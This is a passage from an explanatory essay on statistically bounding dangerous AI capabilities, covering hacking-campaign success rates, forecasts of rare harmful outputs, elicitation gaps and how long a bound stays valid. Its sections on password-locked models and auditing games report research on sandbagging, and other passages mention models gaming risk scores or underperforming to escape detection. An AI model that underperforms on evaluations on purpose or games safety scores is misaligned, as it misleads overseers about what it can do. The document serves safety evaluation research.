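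Real attempts are rarely independent, so the chance of at least one success can be higher or lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give. If a model can always break into one network in a hundred and never into the others, an attacker who tries a hundred random networks once each has about a 63% chance of success, while one who tries a single random network a hundred times has a 1% chance. Attackers can also learn from their failures. If the success rate starts at 0.5% and rises by half a percentage point after each failure, the chance of success within 20 attempts is 66%, compared with 10% if the rate stays constant.

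### What one success costs

Whether an attacker can make 1,000 attempts depends partly on what each one costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore recommends reporting the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. Irregular, a company that tests AI models on hacking challenges, estimates it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. It gives two examples for a model that was then among the most advanced:

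| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, because many attackers could afford these sums. The expected cost is an average, so an attacker with $224 to spend on the first challenge has about a 63% chance of success. Raising the chance to 95% takes about $670.

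An attacker might also pay less than the evaluators did. Successful runs are cheaper because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs continue to a fixed limit. If every successful run on the second challenge cost less than $10, an attacker who stopped all runs at $10 would pay at most $240 per success instead of $965.

These estimates can be very uncertain when successes are few. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce a rate close to the 4.16% in the table. The two-sided 95% interval would then run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success could be from $190 to $38,000.

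If every run fails, evaluators can't calculate a cost per success. Irregular recommends that they instead report how much they spent before stopping, including on tools and human help, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. By the rule of three, if more than a handful of runs all fail, the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spending, at 95% confidence. Spending $10,000 without a success therefore shows only that a success costs at least about $3,300 on average, an amount many criminal groups could pay.

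Cost per success is most useful when attackers can try many targets, lose little by failing and need only an occasional success. It is less useful when the attacker is a state that wants to enter one particular system unnoticed, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders or close the way in. For such an attacker, the chance of success within the first few attempts matters more. Costs also change quickly. Irregular notes that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests also reporting token counts so that readers can update the cost.

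### When a failure does not erase all progress

An attacker who fails partway through a long attack may not have to start over. The milestone method tests each step from a prepared state. In their October 2026 preprint, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what a set of failures at every step implies about a campaign.

In their model, an agent must pass k steps in order, and checkpoints divide the steps into segments. A success moves the agent forward one step, and a failure sends it back to the start of its current segment. They call the case without checkpoints full reset, because every failure erases all progress. They call the case with a checkpoint after every step full retention, because a failure uses one attempt but erases no progress. The budget B is measured in attempts at single steps, so a run that passes two steps and fails the third uses three attempts.

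Under full reset, the agent finishes only if it passes all k steps in an unbroken sequence. The sequence can end at attempt k at the earliest and at attempt B at the latest, which leaves B − k + 1 possible end points. For any one end point, the chance that the attempts leading up to it form such a sequence is at most the product of the step probabilities. The chance of finishing can't exceed the sum over all end points, so

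P(finish within B attempts) ≤ (B − k + 1) · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ

If a task has four steps and the model fails ten times at each, evaluators can rule out, at 97.5% confidence, any combination of step probabilities that would produce forty straight failures less than 2.5% of the time. Among the remaining combinations, the product is largest when all four probabilities are equal. Each can then be at most 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%, so the product is at most 6.02 × 10⁻⁵. Keeping the chance of finishing below 1% requires B − 3 to be at most 166, so the limit is 169 attempts.

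Under full retention, the agent needs only four successes, with any number of failures in between. If each step succeeds 8.8% of the time, the chance of four or more successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the limit is ten attempts. With 169 attempts, the same agent would finish more than 99.9% of the time.

The general formula in the preprint counts the possible end points for every segment, and it can also handle a single checkpoint halfway:

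| Where a failure sends the agent | Upper bound on the chance of finishing | Attempts that keep the chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the beginning | (B − 3) · p₁p₂p₃p₄ | 169 |
| Back to the beginning, or to a checkpoint after step two | ½(B − 2)(B − 3) · p₁p₂p₃p₄ | 20 |
| Nowhere | calculated exactly | 10 |

More testing helps far less when the agent keeps its progress. With forty failures at each step instead of ten, the limit rises from 169 to 37,061 attempts under full reset, but only from 10 to 37 under full retention. The extra failures cut each step's bound to about a quarter, which divides the product of the four bounds by more than 200. An agent that keeps its progress can offset the lower bound at each step by making about four times as many attempts. To bound the chance of success in a campaign of a million attempts at 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed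 trials under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

Attackers can often keep their progress after a failure. Someone who saves a copy of a virtual machine after each step can return to it if the next step fails, and a stolen password may still work after a later step fails. Full reset is more plausible if defenders notice failed attempts and shut the intruder out. An evaluator who assumes full reset should therefore explain what would force an attacker to start again.

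Checkpoints also affect which steps are worth testing. With a large enough budget, the agent will almost certainly complete a short segment eventually, so failures on that segment's steps provide hardly any reassurance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, for large budgets and small risks, the most efficient test divides nearly all its trials equally among the steps of the segments that remain hard to complete.

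### Conditions on the real campaign

The limits apply to a real campaign only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent moves through the task as the model describes. It can't skip a step, reach the goal by another route, or keep progress that a failure is supposed to erase.
- Every attempt at a step uses one unit of the budget, though the agent may stop early.
- Whatever has happened so far, the next attempt is no more likely to succeed than the true success rate for that step in the evaluators' test. This has to hold for anything the agent remembers and any guidance a user gives it.

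The last condition rules out an agent that improves with practice. It must also hold after every possible history, not just on average, because a hidden common cause can invalidate a cap on averages, as it can a milestone estimate. In the preprint's counterexample, an agent that keeps its progress has two attempts to pass two steps. Every attempt succeeds in 10% of campaigns, for instance because the target's administrator was careless, and none succeeds in the rest. Multiplying the average rates gives a 1% chance of passing both steps, but the true chance is 10%.

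The same hidden factor would make repeated attempts at a single step less dangerous. Ten independent attempts at 10% each would give a 65% chance of at least one success, but if the hidden factor decides the outcome of every attempt, the chance stays at 10% however often the agent tries. A common cause can therefore make a bound that assumes independence too low when the attacker needs several successes, but it makes the bound more cautious when one is enough.

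### The "Implement paper" record

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their model to the published results for "Implement paper", where both Gemini models had the same pattern of failures as in the example above. The limits for a 1% chance are therefore again 169 attempts under full reset and ten under full retention. A computer-assisted proof raises the full-reset limit to 185, and at 186 the chance could exceed 1%. The simple formula is slightly too cautious because it allows a successful sequence to start at any attempt, even in the middle of a run that then fails. The limit is 166 when counted in complete runs from the beginning.

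The original evaluators at Google DeepMind reported an upper bound of 1 in 2,700 per run, which would allow 27 complete runs before the chance of at least one success reached 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues decline to compare their result with that bound because theirs is a confidence bound, the original is a credible bound, and the original evaluators gave no guarantee about repeated attempts.

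They also decline to conclude that either Gemini model would have been safe for 169 attempts. They present their figures as conditional, because prepared starting states, unplanned routes or a hidden common cause could each make the true risk higher. I think this caution is right, because the difference between 10 and 169 attempts comes entirely from an assumption about what is lost when an attempt fails, which the forty runs did not test.

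### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Chatbots raise a different problem because the chance of a harmful answer varies enormously between queries, and a few queries that are unusually effective at producing harmful answers may account for most of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to forecast how a model will behave when it receives many more queries than its evaluators could test.

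They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If users send n queries and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ)

The probability that at least one of many queries works can be high even if no single query is likely to work. In an ordinary test, a query that works once in 1,000 attempts and one that works once in a billion will usually both count as failures. If evaluators instead measure each query's probability of working, they can extrapolate from the highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries.

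The forecast concerns Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues give each query a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the share of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), often follows a straight line on a log scale at the top end:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and converting the score back into a probability gives

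−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−c)

where c = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). The slope a is negative, so c is positive and Q(n) rises with n.

Suppose, for example, that the most effective of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most effective of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the formula applies the same proportional reduction to each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, for the most effective of 10,000 queries, and about 1 in 2,400 for the most effective of 100,000.

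### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the instructions. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts for as many as 500,000, reusing queries to reach the largest numbers. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. The models they tested, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, are now long out of date.

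They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
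| Chance of at least one harmful answer, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large, but the probabilities ranged over dozens of orders of magnitude. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting any answer that contained a key term. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. These models had been trained to refuse such requests, so the forecasts are mainly about how often refusals fail and do not show whether the models lacked the knowledge.

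### Why a forecast gives no guarantee

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were too low 34% of the time. That is reasonable for a best estimate, but a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges for individual forecasts, but list them as something to add.

The forecast also depends on the line continuing beyond the data. If one query in 10,000 uses a particular trick, a test of 1,000 queries will miss the trick about 90% of the time, while a deployment with 100,000 queries will include about ten queries that use it. If the test misses the trick, its ten highest scores provide no information about the most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers.

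In a follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) separated the forecast error into several parts. Chance variation in which queries enter the test makes a forecast from ten scores too high on average. A tail that bends away from the straight line can make it too high or too low, and a missing kind of query makes it too low. They then tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

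Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecasts' average squared error by a factor of about 60. They tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

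The binomial bound needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. After 1,000 random queries without a harmful answer, it limits the rate of harmful answers to 0.3% per query, at 95% confidence, for further queries from the same source. But a rate of 0.3% would make at least one harmful answer nearly certain among 100,000 queries. Forecasts can give a much more informative figure for those 100,000 queries, but they rely on an assumption about the tail that the first 1,000 can't confirm. Simulating real use has a similar limit. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose resolution once an event becomes rare enough.

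### Better estimates for individual queries

Evaluators can improve the forecast's inputs by measuring elicitation probabilities more accurately. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it collects only one answer per query. The researchers put 313 harmful queries to five small models without using jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

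Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results to match the original model. This produced similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Jones and colleagues mostly picked one harmful sentence in advance, which this method doesn't require. But the method does require access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm.

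*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting how many harmful queries an attacker could get answered within N tries, using data from only a few tries at each query.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the highest elicitation probability among unseen queries, and report good accuracy. But they made the queries by rewording 309 originals 25 times each and then split the reworded queries at random, so versions of the same original probably ended up in both the test set and the set they were forecasting. Entirely new queries would be harder to predict.

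Their rewordings also show that a low estimate for one query is poor evidence of what a persistent user could get. For one query, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. For another, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance was zero, and a rewording raised it to 14%.

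## Whether the test drew out as much as a determined user could

A hundred failed trials of a hacking task give an upper bound of 2.95% on the tested rate, under the evaluators' own set-up. A developer who claims that the model is unable to help attackers needs a bound on the reachable rate, under the best set-up that any relevant user could find. The claim therefore depends on a further premise:

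reachable rate ≤ tested rate + margin

If a success rate of 5% would be unacceptable, a bound of 2.95% leaves a margin of about two percentage points. If attackers' success rate could exceed the evaluators' by more than that, the model may be dangerous even though every trial was independent and correctly scored.

Running more trials does not make it more likely that the test drew out as much as a determined user could. Ten thousand trials without a success would lower the upper bound on the success rate to 0.03%, but only for the prompts and tools used. Barnett and Thiergart give an example with GPT-4 Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model. On a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. When a later project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt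 and all of them when allowed several attempts. A million trials in the original set-up would have measured the 5% very precisely, but would not have shown what the model could do with better software.

A margin of a few percentage points may be too small even when measured rates are low, because better elicitation often multiplies the odds of success instead of adding a fixed amount to the rate. Going from 5% to 71% multiplies the odds by about 47, and the same multiplier would raise a rate of 2.95% to about 59%. The factor will probably differ in other cases, and no multiplier can correct for a test that left out something essential. A model that has no way to run code may fail every trial, and we can't infer from that how well it would do with a code interpreter.

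*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says a capability claim that omits the elicitation set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Evaluators must compare their own efforts with what attackers could do to turn it into a claim about attackers.

### Comparing the testers with the people they stand in for

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on the score a particular model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. A team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and the bound holds if the testers are at least as good at getting dangerous results from it. For example, 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists they stand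 in for, and each contractor would probably be more skilled.

The amount of labour matters because, other things being equal, the side that tries more set-ups is more likely to find the best one. If every set-up is a random draw from the same pool, and the testers try n set-ups while the attackers try N, the chance that the testers find the best one is n/(n + N). Testers who try 20 set-ups against the attackers' 2,000 have about a 1% chance, and they would need to try 19 times as many as the attackers to have a 95% chance. Testers with more skill or better access draw from a better pool, which can make up for trying fewer set-ups. The calculation also doesn't give the size of the gap between the attackers' best set-up and the testers' best, which may be small.

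Redwood Research's bound covers only a specified group of people in a fixed setting. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds, which seems to contradict Redwood's claim, but they nearly accept this kind of limited bound for human misuse. For a model that pursues its own aims, they point out, there is no group of people to compare the testers with, so the testers would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities.

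The remaining disagreement is about whether testers can know that they are better than users at drawing out a model's skills. They probably can when the users are amateurs, but it is much harder when the users are governments, because the abilities of state hackers are secret. Barnett and Thiergart add that a government may see little point in working hard to draw skills out of a model that is no better than its own experts, unless the model lets it automate attacks on a scale it couldn't otherwise manage.

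Testers have the greatest advantage over outside users when the model is closed. Outsiders can then only send prompts to a service that the developer monitors, while testers inside the company can switch off refusals and train the model on dangerous tasks. But this access doesn't help testers who fail to think of a better tool. GPT-4 Turbo was a closed model, and the improvement from 5% to 71% came from software built around it.

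Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service. Testers then have to fine-tune the model themselves to match what a customer could get from it, because training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not. The developer can still screen customers' training data, and can withdraw the service if someone finds a dangerous use for it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so attackers can do everything to it that the testers can. Barnett and Thiergart say the two sides are on "essentially the same footing". Redwood Research replies that testers remain competitive with a lone terrorist because they can read the same published methods. This seems right for any given moment, but the developer can't take the weights back, so attackers will still have them when better methods appear.

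No search for ways to draw out a capability is ever complete, so evaluators have to defend their decision to stop. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer could argue that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks, recommends documenting the search and letting independent reviewers examine the transcripts. Developers are often vague about the resources they assume a determined user would have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 75% for tying its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but called for more detail on what it assumes those resources to be.

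### What tools and training can add

Evaluators usually start with a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. A refusal is poor evidence of inability, because an attacker may find a way around it. But removing refusals may not be enough. Redwood Research warns that a model trained only to be helpful could still be somewhat averse to harmful tasks, or could imitate what a person would write instead of working out the best answer.

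The next step is to improve what the model can do. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed early techniques for this, including web browsing, worked examples in the prompt, and agent software that splits a problem among copies of the model. Since the techniques had been tested on different benchmarks, the survey converted each gain into a common unit:

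compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute it would have taken to reach the same score without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator and a search engine, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 20.

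Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. An attacker who couldn't afford to train such a model might therefore be able to afford to improve it substantially. Davidson and colleagues took all their figures from other papers and did not have much confidence in any single one. The gains were also often specific to one kind of task, so a technique that greatly improves a model's arithmetic may not make it any better at hacking.

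Evaluators can also pay outsiders to look for better set-ups. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened two hacking competitions to teams that entered AI systems. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of 400 teams in one competition and the top 10% of 8,000 in the other, for a total of $7,500 in prizes. The AI agents could reliably solve problems that took the median human participant up to an hour. These results suggest that a developer could test many more set-ups for a small sum, although a ranking against human teams does not measure how much the outsiders added to what a company's own testers would have found.

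Testers with access to a closed model's weights can use that access to prepare for prompts they haven't thought of. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested 11 kinds of attack against eight methods for removing knowledge from models and nine models with safety training. Some of the attacks changed the model itself, and their success correlated with the success of held-out prompt-based attacks. This correlation doesn't establish an upper bound, because one unusually effective prompt could still beat every attack in the test.

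### More computing power per attempt

A model may fail a task only because it runs out of tokens. In an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models far more tokens per attempt than evaluators usually allow. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, worked on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. When the text grew too long, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary.

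The table gives the average gain from raising the token limit from the highest budget in typical use to the study's own limit.

| Benchmark | Typical limit | Limit in the study | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
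| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain by about 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the programming and computer tasks were small because evaluators already use large budgets for them, so the study raised those budgets much less. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped even though the limit rose more than 600-fold.

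McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's existing results on 71 hacking puzzles, with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models in those results were still improving at the limit. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

To decide whether a model was still improving, the researchers compared its score at the token limit with its score at half the limit, and scaled the difference to a tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a gain below one percentage point as a plateau. That threshold is reasonable for describing benchmark scores but too coarse for bounding the probability of a rare success. A model whose score rises by 0.9 points with each tenfold increase would count as having plateaued, yet it could go from 0% to 0.9% with ten times the tokens and to 1.8% with a hundred times.

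Letting the model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model learnt whether each answer was correct and 9 when it did not. Attackers sometimes get this kind of feedback. Someone breaking into a computer can see at once whether an exploit worked, while someone following laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks. A test that allows one answer without feedback could therefore imitate the laboratory attacker's situation fairly well but the hacker's poorly.

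The study used deliberately simple methods, and McFadyen and colleagues describe its results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. An attacker can also improve the set-up before using it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) modelled attackers who divide a fixed amount of computing power between adapting a hacking agent and running it. Even a small budget was enough to improve the agent considerably, and repeatedly refining its prompt worked better than running it more often.

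How much the test drew out matters for any bound on a campaign of repeated attempts. Suppose an attacker has the resources for 100 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success. Making all 100 gives a 9.5% chance of at least one success. If the attacker instead uses half of those resources to build a better set-up that raises the chance per attempt to 1%, the remaining 50 attempts give a just under 40% chance of at least one success.

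### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

These experiments measure how much better a model can do with more help, but not how much ability remains undiscovered. Measuring that requires a model whose full ability is already known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For example, a coding model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

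Fine-tuning on good solutions worked very well when the answers were long. For programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, 512 examples were not much better than four, and one was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. The method also worked across different kinds of problem, and training on one ability could recover another that had a different password.

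Fine-tuning did not always recover the full ability. When the task was to explain errors in code, fine-tuning on good examples never matched the model's performance with the password. Poor examples also left part of the ability hidden, however many the researchers used. If they had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, they could usually recover most of the ability with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

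Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, later hid abilities in a similar way in a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Training on one correct example of the evaluation task again restored full performance, but training on examples of other tasks did not, which limits the earlier finding that such training carries over between tasks. The hidden abilities simulated sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. At first, testers who did not know which models had hidden abilities classified only one of five models correctly.

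Fine-tuning sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming, which makes it harder to tell which models are. This matters less for an upper bound, because the evaluators want the highest rate they can reach, whether training reveals an existing skill or teaches a new one. If attackers can't fine-tune the model, the bound may be higher than necessary, but that is safer than a bound that is too low.

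Taylor and colleagues point out that a planted ability may be easier to recover than one that evaluators have missed for other reasons. Researchers also know how to demonstrate a planted ability, but if a model could find a type of security flaw that no human has discovered, nobody could write the training examples. The best approach for a model may also differ from the best approach for a person. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. It suggests that a model trained to copy people might perform worse than one left to find its own method.

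Reinforcement learning does not need human solutions, but the model has to succeed occasionally for training to reinforce what worked. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 training attempts will include no successes. Training that fails to raise the success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Giving partial credit for intermediate steps can help if the evaluators know which steps lead to success.

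### Testing an open-weight model before release

OpenAI tried to find the reachable rate directly before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as attackers and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two areas. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code.

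The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests of the larger model and agreed that it did not reach that level. Testing a fine-tuned model gave much better evidence about what attackers could do than testing the unmodified model would have. OpenAI describes its own training methods as leading the field, and few attackers in 2025 could have fine-tuned the model better.

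However, the conclusion is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. If the tests had underrated o3, a model that scored lower on them could also be dangerous. The fine-tuning also showed only what one company could achieve before release with the methods it had then. The weights would remain available indefinitely, so others could later try better methods on them.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to judge how much risk the release would add. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This supports the claim that the release added little risk, since attackers already had something similar. It doesn't put an upper bound on what gpt-oss can do, because the models could have similar scores and all be dangerous.

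### Choosing a margin of safety

Since testers may have missed something, a developer who argues that a model cannot cause serious harm should show that it is far from being able to. This distance is the margin of safety, and developers can express it by task difficulty as well as success rate. For hacking, evaluators might order tasks from exploiting a known flaw in one machine, to moving through a small network, to attacking a defended company without help. A model that can do only the first task has a much larger margin than one that can also do the second, even if both always fail the third, because better tools would have to improve it more before it could do the third.

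Success on easier tasks is a useful warning only if the ability to do them appears before the dangerous ability, with enough of a gap between the two. Barnett and Thiergart argue that neither the order nor the gap is certain, because a single improvement could give a model both abilities at once. The GPT-4 Turbo result shows how far a score can move without any change to the model. Evaluators can partly check the assumption by adding better tools one at a time and recording whether performance on the easier tasks rises gradually or in jumps.

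Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level of capability that evaluators consider hazardous. Their unit gives a rough way to choose the size of the buffer. If a typical technique is worth five times the training compute and some are worth twenty, a developer could estimate from earlier models how well a model trained with twenty times as much compute would do on the dangerous task. If that model would probably fail too, the buffer covers most single techniques in the survey. It might not cover several at once, since combining cleaner training data with majority voting was worth more than 2,000 times the compute on two mathematics benchmarks.

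A margin measured on an old model may also be too small for its successor. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the AISI study stopped improving early as the token budget grew, while later ones mostly kept improving. Evaluators who measured the gain from extra computing power on the oldest models would have underestimated it for the newest.

### How a bound ages

A bound that was correct on the day of the test can later become too low, because people keep improving the tools around a model. Suppose the reachable rate is at most 0.5% at release, 4% would be unacceptable, and better tools double the rate every six months. The bound would then reach 4% after 18 months, or after nine months if the rate doubled every three. These doubling times are invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real one from how much older models have improved since their release.

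Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as tools improve, with each test covering only the period until the next. The margin can then be smaller. With a doubling every six months, a developer who retests every six months and needs another three to respond must allow for a roughly 2.8-fold increase between one test and the end of the response. But this works only if the developer can respond, for instance by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. If someone steals the weights, the developer can still learn that the model has become more dangerous but can do little about it.

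The margin for every open-weight release likewise has to cover all the tools that anyone will build while attackers still want to use the model. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. Attackers will probably switch to stronger open models eventually, which limits how long the old bound matters but doesn't make it more accurate.

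### Detecting a dangerous model late

Tests can also be late to detect that new models have crossed a threshold. In the theoretical preprint *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) derive how late detection is likely to be. They place danger on a single scale and estimate a model's level as the highest that any test detects. This estimate is a lower bound on the true level because they assume that tests can miss an ability but never raise a false alarm.

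Let r(u) be the detection rate, which describes how sensitive the tests are at level u. If the threshold is y* and the model has reached a higher level y, the chance that no test reveals the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y

If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance that the tests miss the model is e^(−kd), where d is how many levels the model is past the threshold. At a rate of 0.5 per level, the tests would miss a model 61% of the time if it were one level past the threshold and 37% of the time if it were two levels past. At a rate of 2 per level, these chances fall to 14% and 2%.

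In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and each new generation of models is one level more dangerous than the last. It compares strong tests with tests that have a quarter of the detection rate, and also includes a case where evaluators do hardly any testing above level 6.

| Tests | Average delay, in generations | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
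|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 0.5 | close to 0 |
| Weak at every level | 1.5 | just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above | just under 0.5 | about 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above | 1.27 | about 40% |

The average delay covers only the crossings that the tests eventually detect, so it falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when the weak tests get even worse. Tests can therefore have a short average delay and still miss many crossings. Testing only well beyond the threshold does not solve the problem either, since the tests then detect nothing until the models are far past it.

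The numbers are illustrative, but the formula can also be used to set a margin above the highest detected level. If the detection rate is constant, the probability that the model's true level is more than m levels above the highest detected one is e^(−km). Keeping this probability to 5% requires a margin of about 3/k, which has the same form as the rule of three. The margin would be 1.5 levels with the stronger tests and six levels, more than half of the scale, with the weaker ones.

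To use such a margin, evaluators would need to know the detection rate above the levels they have observed. They can estimate it at lower levels by testing models known to have the ability, but there may be no such model at the levels that matter most. Bova and colleagues expect detection to become harder at those levels, partly because competition draws money away from testing and partly because more dangerous models may have reasons to underperform.

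## From a bound on the success rate to a probability that the capability exists

When a model fails 299 independent trials of a hacking task, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is at most 1%. The other 5% is the chance that a model with a 1% success rate would fail every trial, not the chance that this model is dangerous. A regulator wants to know the chance that a model that failed every trial has a 1% success rate, which depends on how common models with that success rate are.

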